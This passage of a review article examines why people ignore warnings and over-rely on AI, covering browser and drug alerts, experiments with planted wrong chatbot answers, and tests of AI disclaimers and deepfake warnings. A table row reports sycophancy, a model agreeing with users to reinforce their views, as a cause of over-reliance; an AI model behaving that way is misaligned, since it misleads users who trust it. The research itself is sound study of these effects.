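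False alarms explain part of the pattern. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, whereas many identity warnings came from harmless sites with badly configured certificates. Repetition within the study period is a less convincing explanation. Over roughly five weeks, Chrome installations that showed any malware warnings averaged about 2.8 of them, and those that showed any identity warnings averaged about 3.7, yet the clickthrough rate was three times as high for identity warnings.

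Among Chrome's identity warnings, however, the most common error also had the highest clickthrough rate. Certificates from an untrusted issuer caused 56% of these warnings, and users clicked through 81.8% of them. Expired certificates caused 17.6% of the warnings and had a clickthrough rate of 57.4%. Users also clicked through the most common error faster. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with warning fatigue, but users may also have learned that the error was usually harmless.

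The difference between the browsers comes partly from how clickthroughs were counted. Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site and Chrome did not, so a person who visited the same flagged site nine times could add one clickthrough to Firefox's figures and nine to Chrome's. Chrome also did not let users bypass identity warnings on some important sites, so its figures left out cases where people might have been more careful.

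Requiring more clicks did not seem to deter users. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass, one more than Firefox's, but had a higher clickthrough rate. Users also rarely sought details, opening "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's identity warnings. Putting the details on the warning page may work better. Chrome named the certificate error there, and clickthrough rates differed by 24.4 percentage points between errors. Firefox showed the error only in a later dialog, where users confirmed nearly all types at similar rates.

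These results are good evidence that people will heed some warnings. But unlike the notice under a chatbot's answer, a browser's malware warning concerns one particular site, is almost always right, blocks the page until the user decides, and offers an easy way to leave. Even successful warnings may leave people confused about the danger. An abstract on Google Research's *Adrienne Porter Felt* page reports that better designs have raised adherence, but that earlier work suggests many people still do not understand the warnings.

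### App permissions and consent dialogs

Early versions of Android showed a list of permissions before installing an app, such as access to the user's contacts or the ability to send text messages. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both studies, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory, 42% did not know the permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed.

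Most survey respondents said they had rejected at least one app because of its permissions, but only 20% of laboratory participants could describe such an occasion in detail. The laboratory study was small, and neither result is based on counts of real installations.

People can't act sensibly on a warning they don't understand, and the low comprehension scores suggest that this is a problem the five explanations leave out. Felt and colleagues use a model in which a person must notice a warning, understand it, believe it, care enough to respond, and then act. If any step fails, the later ones don't matter. Habituation is a failure to notice, a credibility floor limits how far a warning can change belief, and the effort of checking reduces the motivation to act.

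Vance et al. (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured habituation in a field experiment with permission warnings. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 people downloaded and ranked three apps from an unfamiliar app store. About a third of the warnings they saw listed a risky permission. One group always saw the same warning design, and the other saw a design that kept changing. At the start, both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55% with the fixed design and 76% with the changing one. Adherence partly recovered after a break of a day or more.

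Installing a risky app did not harm anyone in the experiment, so participants may also have learned that they could safely ignore the warnings. But this was equally true of both groups, so habituation better explains the 21-point gap between them. Either cause could explain the smaller decline with the changing design.

Habits may also carry over between dialogs that look similar. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed variations of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests, and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary, made people less likely to consent. The researchers concluded that software license agreements had probably trained people to accept such dialogs blindly. People could therefore accept a new prompt blindly the first time they see it, especially if it looks like a license agreement.

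### Drug alerts that doctors override

Prescribing software interrupts doctors with an alert when a drug may endanger a patient, for example because of an allergy or another medicine. Doctors can usually override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Rates have stayed high for two decades. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023), doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

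Overriding an alert can be the right decision, since the patient may have taken the same drug combination safely for years, or the doctor may plan to monitor for side effects. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, primary care practices had screened their drug-interaction alerts to reduce unimportant ones, but clinicians still accepted only 40% of 24,849 alerts. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the clinicians with the highest override rates and found 68.2% appropriate. The other overrides increased the risk of problems such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

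False alarms and habit can reinforce each other. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how repeated false alarms can lead doctors to override alerts automatically and so miss the ones that matter.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the possible causes using records from 112 clinicians in New York. Most of the alerts were reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient that year. The number of patients they saw made no clear difference.

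If simple habituation were the cause, acceptance of a new reminder should have fallen in the months after its introduction. Ancker and colleagues found no such decline, although they could follow only six new reminders. In an earlier study they cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The effect of repeated reminders could reflect either habituation or false alarms, because a reminder that the clinician has already considered usually adds no information.

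*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) provides further evidence that warnings do not inevitably lose effect. The alerts warn clinicians about painkillers such as ibuprofen when a patient has a gene variant that slows the breakdown of some of these drugs. Clinicians accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts, and the annual rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted 40% when the patient had a previous prescription for such a drug and about 96% otherwise. They were evidently still considering the patient's history, although some may just have been reluctant to change an existing treatment.

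### Proposed causes of over-reliance on language models

A chatbot's wrong answer may give the user reasons to believe it, unlike a suspicious website or a drug alert. Ibrahim and colleagues divide the possible causes of over-reliance into features of the model, the system around it and the user. The evidence they cite varies considerably.

| Proposed cause | How it could lead to over-reliance | Evidence |
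|---|---|---|
| Fluent certainty (model) | Users mistake confident, polished or expert-sounding prose for accuracy | Studies show that signs of uncertainty change reliance |
| Sycophancy (model) | The model agrees with users and reinforces what they already think | Studies document the behavior; its effect on over-reliance is less direct |
| Human-like manner (model) | Empathy and follow-up questions make the model seem competent and trustworthy | Research links manner to perceptions; the link from emotional attachment to reliance needs more study |
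| Explanations (system) | An explanation can make an answer more convincing or easier to check | Experiments, including the maze studies |
| Lack of friction (system) | Nothing prompts the user to stop and think | Studies show that added friction can change reliance |
| Limited time and capacity (user) | Checking demands more effort than the user can spare | Mainly a theoretical argument, though the maze studies support the role of effort |
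| Low "need for cognition" (user) | People who enjoy effortful thinking less may examine answers less | An experiment with an earlier kind of AI |
| Poor generalization (user) | Success on one task leads users to expect success on another | Studies of how people predict a model's performance |

The evidence is strongest for features that experimenters can easily add or remove, such as expressions of uncertainty and extra steps. Sycophancy or a human-like manner could plausibly cause people to follow wrong answers, but this effect is harder to isolate because these traits run through a whole conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge a general lack of empirical evidence about over-reliance on language models. In most of the few recent experiments they discuss, participants judge whether factual statements are true or false.

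## Experiments on how often people follow wrong AI answers

Several newer experiments measure over-reliance with harder tasks than judging whether a statement is true. They show how people respond to a chatbot's wrong answers before a disclaimer or confidence display is added. In some, people followed about three-quarters of the wrong answers they saw, while in others they ignored a lot of correct advice.

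### Reasoning puzzles and "cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong answer, in roughly equal numbers, with a short explanation each time. Participants could ask it as much as they liked or ignore it.

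Participants with access to a chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These figures include the puzzles on which they didn't consult it. They were also more confident than people working alone (77% versus 65%), and their confidence did not clearly fall when they had been given more wrong answers.

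The figure of about 80% is at the high end; across all three of the paper's experiments, with 1,372 participants, people followed 73.2% of the wrong answers they consulted. Nobody answered before seeing the advice, so both figures include people who would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. The accuracy scores allow a rough correction for this. Access to a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. If that loss came entirely from the 52.8% of questions on which people consulted it, the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27% of those cases. In roughly another 53%, people followed a wrong answer but would probably have been wrong without it.

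Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They counted every wrong answer that people followed as surrender, but they did not observe how closely people examined the answers. Someone could think about a puzzle for a minute and still find the tempting answer convincing. People who trusted AI more did follow more wrong answers, and in the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer.

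In a second experiment with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per question. Accuracy without the chatbot fell from 46.9% to 32.6% with the time limit, but the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that people followed hardly changed (74.6% without the limit and 72.3% with it). Time pressure doesn't seem to be the main reason people follow wrong answers to puzzles like these. However, people with the time limit who rejected a wrong answer were more likely to replace it with another wrong one.

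The third experiment tested a remedy on 450 people recruited online. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and found out immediately after each question whether they were right. The other group got neither payment for accuracy nor feedback. The sensitivity and bias figures below come from applying the signal detection formulas to the published rates.

| | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
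|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right* | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong* | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| Response bias | −1.00 | −0.81 |
| Accuracy without the AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

*Only questions on which people consulted the AI.

Incentives and feedback made people much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but only slightly less inclined to accept answers in general. A good safeguard should have the same effect. Much of the improvement probably came from people working harder on the puzzles, since accuracy without the AI also rose. People given incentives and feedback were still far less accurate when the chatbot was wrong (45.5%) than when they had no chatbot (64.2%).

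The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. A chatbot could not easily give the same feedback, because a system that knew its answer was wrong could correct it instead of waiting for the user to accept it.

### Film questions and the missing "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people who don't know an answer still decline to give one when an AI offers an answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were each asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could leave any of them unanswered.

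The researchers asked about details that online text rarely mentions so that the language model Step 3.5 Flash would get them wrong, and it almost always did. In experiment 1a, participants could ask the live model the questions, but it failed to respond to about 10% of requests. The later experiments used recordings of its wrong answers. In experiments 1a to 3, people chose whether to see the advice, and in experiment 4 it appeared automatically beside each question. The comparison groups had no AI. In the groups with stakes, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for answering "I don't know".

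| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310 people) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812 people), no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843 people), no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853 people), no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
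| 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

"I don't know" answers fell the most in experiment 1b, from 44% to 3%. The paper's headline fall in accuracy, from 27.5% to 9.2%, is an average over the groups without stakes in experiments 2 to 4. In experiment 2, the average confidence rating without stakes rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 when people had access to the AI.

The AI's wrong advice replaced correct answers as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge. In experiment 4, without AI or stakes, 27% of responses were right, 35% were "I don't know", and 38% were wrong. With AI, 92% were wrong. If people had used the advice only when they had no idea, the share of right answers would have stayed the same, but it fell by about three-quarters.

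Having something at stake helped a little. In experiment 3, people asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions with stakes, compared with 5.3 without. They also got more answers right and were somewhat more willing to say "I don't know". The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on this willingness, but they found no sign of that in any of the three experiments.

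If an AI is right 95% of the time, people who would otherwise say "I don't know" should usually take its answer, so answering more questions isn't a mistake in itself. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a mostly accurate AI. The task also gave people little chance to detect an error. Someone who had never seen the film had no reason to doubt a wrong color unless they knew that chatbots are generally weak on such details.

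### Doctors given flawed suggestions

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o as well as conventional medical resources. Half of the doctors were offered the model's original suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. According to the trial's registration on MedPath, these errors were meant to be subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

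Assessors who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning behind each diagnosis. The average score was 84.9% for doctors given the original suggestions and 73.3% for those given the flawed set, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original suggestions and 76.1% with the flawed set.

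If those averages cover all six cases, and the flawed suggestions caused the entire drop in accuracy, first-choice accuracy in the three flawed cases was about 62%. On that estimate, the doctors still reached the right diagnosis in most of the flawed cases. But NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the averages suggest.

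*Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), the trial's entry in another registry, treats a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations despite evidence against them. But the gap could also arise because doctors in the comparison group had correct suggestions in all six cases, while the others had them in only three. Without a group that worked unaided, the trial can't show how much of the gap comes from bad advice and how much from missing good advice. Its estimate is also imprecise because it included only 44 doctors.

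An earlier experiment on radiologists found larger effects, though it used a simulated AI system rather than a chatbot. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The system's suggestions were right for the first ten, to establish its credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

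### Correct advice that people did not use

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a web search or their own knowledge. The researchers did not plant errors in the models' answers. Each person answered one or two of ten medical scenarios, choosing how urgently to seek care and listing the conditions that had influenced the choice. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

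When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

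Some of the trouble began with users' first messages, which described the symptoms incompletely in 16 of 30 sampled conversations. Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, roughly twice as often as users included one in their final answers. Many users therefore received a relevant suggestion and did not use it.

Users were also poor at choosing between suggestions. The conditions they listed were relevant 38.7% of the time, compared with 34.0% for those the models mentioned, so users would have done almost as well by picking from the models' suggestions at random. A warning that made them doubt every suggestion equally would not have helped them choose better.

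Doctors can also fail to benefit from good AI advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians who had the model may have rejected good suggestions or, like some of the people in Britain, failed to ask for them in a useful way.

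In the 10 datasets that Berger and colleagues analyzed, people who disagreed with an AI rejected 80% of its wrong advice, which seems to be the opposite of cognitive surrender. The contrast is partly due to measurement, because the 80% figure covers only disagreements, while the puzzle experiments count every wrong answer. A fairer comparison still leaves a large gap. If people who consulted the chatbot in the first puzzle experiment were as able as those who worked alone, they kept only about 40% of the answers they would otherwise have got right. In the film experiment with automatic advice and no stakes, people kept about a quarter.

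Some of the remaining gap may arise because participants in the puzzle and film experiments could see the AI's answer before forming their own. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both lay people and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first.

### From planted errors to ordinary use

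These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users are misled, because that also depends on how often the AI is wrong. It was wrong about half the time in the puzzle experiments and almost always in the film experiments. If people ask a chatbot 100 questions and follow 80% of its wrong answers, they follow 40 wrong answers when half of its answers are wrong, but four when 5% are wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

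In the first puzzle experiment, people did better with a chatbot than alone, even though it was wrong half the time. They got about 51% right, averaged across the two kinds of question, compared with 46% for people working alone. If people behaved the same way with a better or worse chatbot, access would raise their accuracy whenever it was right more than about 36% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 69%, and a safeguard that merely discouraged them from consulting it would lose them far more right answers than it gained.

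People might behave differently with a more reliable chatbot, though. They would have fewer reasons to doubt it and less to gain from checking each answer, so they could follow a larger share of its mistakes. Experiments with frequent errors may therefore exaggerate how many wrong answers people encounter while understating how readily they accept each one.

How often people follow wrong answers also depends on the kind of error. Researchers planted wrong answers that were tempting, subtle or hard to judge from memory, but real errors can be more obvious. In one conversation that Bean and colleagues examined, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number, a mistake that a British user has a fair chance of noticing. Other real errors, such as advising someone with a brain hemorrhage to lie down, are as plausible as any that researchers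 have planted.

Ordinary users can also look things up, but Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help. The experiments therefore show whether people doubt an answer or can work out a better one, but not whether they would search for one. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people who rejected the AI's answers had checked them elsewhere. The doctors in Pakistan could use other medical resources and still did worse with flawed suggestions.

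Participants had little to lose, and people may be more careful with their own health or money. But the stakes in the film experiments were meaningful relative to the pay. In experiment 4, under the stated payment rule, automatic advice left the average participant about 35 cents worse off over the six questions, nearly as much as the basic fee of 30 pence. Every question came with a reminder of the rule, yet 79% of responses with automatic advice were wrong, compared with 34% without AI.

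## Experiments on general disclaimers

Researchers have tested general disclaimers on medical students, paid volunteers and a university class. The results are mixed and seem to depend largely on whether participants could check what they read.

### Medical students and ChatGPT's standard warning

Kıyak and colleagues gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each made deliberately ambiguous by including signs of two possible diagnoses. After choosing a diagnosis, students read a message, presented as ChatGPT's, explaining why the other one was correct. They could then change or keep their answer. Some students, chosen at random, also saw ChatGPT's standard warning, displayed prominently.

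Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59), where 1 would mean no difference. The weight of advice was 0.15, half the average of 0.30 in an earlier pooled analysis of advice-taking experiments. The idea of a credibility floor comes from this trial. Kıyak and colleagues conclude that the students already trusted ChatGPT too little for a warning to matter much.

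The two percentages are nearly identical, but the result is uncertain. If students change 15.3% of their diagnoses without a warning, an odds ratio of 0.46 means they change roughly 8% with one, and an odds ratio of 2.59 means they change roughly 32%. The data are therefore compatible with a warning either halving or doubling the use of advice.

A floor effect is only one possible explanation, since a rate of 15% could still have fallen somewhat. The students may have been reluctant to abandon a diagnosis they had just committed to, or some may not have read the warning. A better test would be to show the same warning to people who trust ChatGPT more.

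The comparison with 0.30 is also rough. Students choosing between only two diagnoses can't move part of the way toward the advice, so the weight of advice is the share of cases in which they switched. Someone who would move 30% of the way toward a suggested number might not switch diagnoses at all.

Because the cases had no single right answer, the experiment can't show whether students relied on ChatGPT appropriately. They rejected about 85% of its advice, which would be serious under-reliance if the advice were usually right.

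There was one hint that the warning affected students' thinking. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned students explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others. The difference may be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if a warning made people think harder about advice without changing how often they took it.

### Two experiments in Toronto

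Bo and colleagues used questions that had right answers, and gave good and bad advice about equally often, so their results can show whether a disclaimer improves people's judgment. After answering alone, participants saw advice from GPT-4o in one of four forms, with about 100 people in each group:

- **Plain advice** recommended an answer and gave a short explanation.
- **Disclaimer** added a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
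- **Highlighting** marked words in red or pink if the model had scored them as less likely to come next.
- **Implicit answer** gave the argument or the steps of the calculation but left participants to work out the answer.

In the table, "following advice" on the counting task means moving one's answer more than halfway toward the advice. The sensitivity and bias figures come from applying the signal detection formulas to the published rates.

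| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logic questions** | | | | |
| Followed helpful advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Followed harmful advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Ratio of the two | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Response bias | −0.28 | −0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| **Counting task** | | | | |
| Followed helpful advice | 80% | 74% | 80% | 45% |
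| Followed harmful advice | 61% | 53% | 58% | 45% |
| Ratio of the two | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.01 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Response bias | −0.56 | −0.36 | −0.52 | 0.13 |

On the logic questions, people followed harmful advice less often with all three interventions. They also followed helpful advice less often with highlighting and implicit answers, although those drops could be due to chance. They followed helpful advice more often only with the disclaimer. With it, sensitivity rose from 0.26 to 0.70 while bias hardly changed.

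On the counting task, the disclaimer made people slightly less likely to follow either kind of advice, and sensitivity stayed the same. The ratio rose somewhat more under stricter and looser definitions of following, but never by enough to rule out chance. Implicit answers did worst, because many people seem to have ignored advice they had to calculate themselves.

The disclaimer's effect on the logic questions was the only statistically significant improvement in the ratio among 12 comparisons, and it barely passed the usual threshold (p = 0.04). Bo and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests and acknowledge that doing so could change which results are significant. The logic task had only two questions, and participants' final accuracy did not differ clearly between the groups.

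If the improvement is real, one plausible reason is that participants could check a logic question by thinking, since everything they needed was on the screen. The researchers asked them not to use outside resources, and they couldn't ask the chatbot follow-up questions, so they could "verify" the advice only by rereading the question and reconsidering the argument. An estimate of the number of beans in a photographed jar is harder to check this way because many of the beans are hidden.

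The disclaimer also seems to have helped people's confidence match their performance on the logic questions. It was the only condition in which people gained less confidence from following bad advice than from following good advice. People who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as people who didn't, but rated it less helpful.

Bo, Kumar and colleagues, in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, had earlier tested a disclaimer in a university course on databases. For bonus marks, 199 students answered a difficult question with five options, any number of which could be right. They could then revise their answers with help from a GPT-4-based tutor. For about half of the students, the researchers instructed the tutor to end every reply with a reminder of its limitations, so the wording varied between replies, unlike a fixed notice at the bottom of the screen.

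The tutor was bad at this question. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 after using it, yet became more confident in their answers. Those who saw the disclaimer lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for the others. A gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the disclaimer did nothing. Students with the disclaimer also wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22, perhaps because they gave it more detail or questioned its replies.

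Before the exercise, these students had rated their trust in chatbots' accuracy at only 3.15 out of 7. If the disclaimer did help them, a warning can sometimes help people whose trust is already low. But the experiment can't show whether the students judged advice better, because the tutor's help did more harm than good on average, and anything that made students use it less would have raised their marks. The instruction to add a disclaimer could also have changed the rest of the tutor's replies.

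No student mentioned the disclaimer in written comments afterward. Several asked for citations or links to course material so that they could check answers more easily. Others did not want to have to check answers at all, and one wanted a guarantee that the tutor would be responsible for any mistakes in its information.

### False answers and a one-sided article

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest sign that a general disclaimer can improve judgment. The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer 54 general-knowledge questions correctly, then write two false versions of each answer, one with a minor error and one with a major error. For example, when the correct answer was that something is white, the minor error changed the color to pale violet. The major error changed it to neon green and added that space agencies were keeping this secret.

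Each of 419 Americans saw 18 answers, of which six were correct, six had minor errors and six had major ones. For 212 of the participants, every answer came with a notice adapted from the earlier ChatGPT disclaimer that Willison had called clearly inadequate. Participants rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). The researchers counted a false answer as detected if the participant rated it 1 or 2.

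| Answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Detected, no warning | Detected, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Minor error | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Major error | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48.4% | 57.4% |

The warning lowered the ratings of false answers but not of correct ones, so it helped participants tell them apart. However, warned participants still missed more than two-thirds of the minor errors. Because ratings of correct answers did not fall, the warning would be useful even for a chatbot that is usually right, if people reacted to it in the same way.

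The experiment's results might not carry over to everyday chatbot use. Two-thirds of the answers in the experiment were false, so the warning was a false alarm much less often than it would be with a more accurate chatbot. Participants also had to judge accuracy, which ordinary users rarely set out to do. The warning had no clear effect on whether participants liked or shared false answers, although it made them a little more likely to click "dislike".

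Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, found no benefit from ChatGPT's current disclaimer. In their first experiment, they divided 603 Americans into six groups. Most groups read a one-sided article, written mostly by ChatGPT, in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. One group then saw the disclaimer. After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated their agreement with claims related to the article and their trust in AI-generated information.

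The article influenced people about equally with and without the disclaimer. The data were almost six times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect on agreement as if it had one. The disclaimer did not clearly lower trust in AI either, but the evidence for no effect on trust was much weaker, with the data only 1.6 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. In *The Transparency Trap*, average trust in AI-generated information also stayed above the midpoint of the scale when participants saw disclaimers.

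Another group in the first experiment read a 174-word explanation of how AI can repeat human biases and make things up before they read the article. The explanation lowered their general trust in AI-generated information, but they agreed with the article's claims about as much as people who had not read the explanation.

A second experiment, with 620 people, tested the effect of telling readers what is wrong with an article. This time the article contained seven misleading arguments, some with invented experts and statistics. One group then read a short correction, which summarized common criticisms of the theory and said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading. The correction reduced the article's influence. A longer version of the general explanation again lowered trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. People who read both the correction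 and the explanation gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never seen the misleading arguments.

The correction had a statistically significant effect and the general explanation did not, but when Spearing and colleagues compared the two groups directly, they found no clear difference.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers warned about AI in general did not know enough economics to see the flaws in the article. A warning can motivate people to look for errors, but they also need to be able to find them, which could help explain why the warning in *Fakes of Varying Shades* worked better. People who become suspicious of an answer about neon green can use common sense, but readers need more than suspicion to discover that an economist or a conference does not exist. Nahar and colleagues similarly note that their participants may have been better than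 most people at recognizing falsehoods.

### Deepfakes that influence viewers despite a warning

Experiments on deepfakes, realistic videos that AI has created or altered, can directly compare a general warning with one about a particular item. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a secretly filmed video of an invented local official admitting to taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a version with a different face swapped in. The general warning asked viewers to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". The specific warning stated that the video had been flagged as a deepfake, and some people saw this warning before the real recording.

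Viewers then rated whether Carter was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes). The table gives the averages from the second of three experiments, which had 275 participants.

| | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt, fake video | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Guilt, real video | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Belief that the fake video was fake | 0.27 | 0.18 | 1.88 |
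| Belief that the real video was fake | 0.33 | −0.18 | 0.97 |

The general warning did not make people more likely to think either video was a deepfake, but it did make them less willing to call Carter guilty, whether the confession was fake or real. The drop was larger for the fake video, but with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment found no clear evidence that the effect of warnings differed between the two videos. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general deepfake warnings because they may make people cynical about genuine videos.

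*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* reports a similar problem. Participants watched five videos after learning that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked out the single fake and no others, and nearly half wrongly flagged more than one.

The specific warning persuaded many viewers that the fake video was fake, but it affected guilt ratings about as much as the general warning did. It also made viewers more likely to think that the real video was fake, so a specific warning can mislead people when it is wrong.

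People who believed the warning often still used the video. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the fake confession after a specific warning agreed that it was a deepfake. More than half of those 52 still judged Carter guilty and cited the video as a reason. In a comparison group that saw a version with noise covering the confession, 12% did so.

The fictional setting may have contributed to this. Participants knew nothing else about Carter, and some may have treated the confession as part of the story even though the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they can't rule this out.

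*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports the same partial effect in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. The deepfake video showed a woman accusing an invented politician of a hit-and-run. A specific warning lowered viewers' ratings of his guilt, but those ratings were still higher than the ratings from people who had not seen the video. One explanation is that the warning gave viewers no other account of who was driving. Someone who learns that a chatbot's answer is doubtful may likewise keep using it if they have no better one.

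In their second experiment, an introduction to the video presented the woman either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The warning lowered guilt ratings in both cases, but by more when she was introduced as a doctor. This fits the credibility floor, which predicts that a warning has less effect on viewers who already have reasons to doubt the speaker.

### General warnings and descriptions of where an AI fails

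Blanchard and colleagues conclude in their review that general warnings are among the easiest measures for organizations to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. They consider it more promising to draw attention to the kinds of content that an AI often gets wrong.

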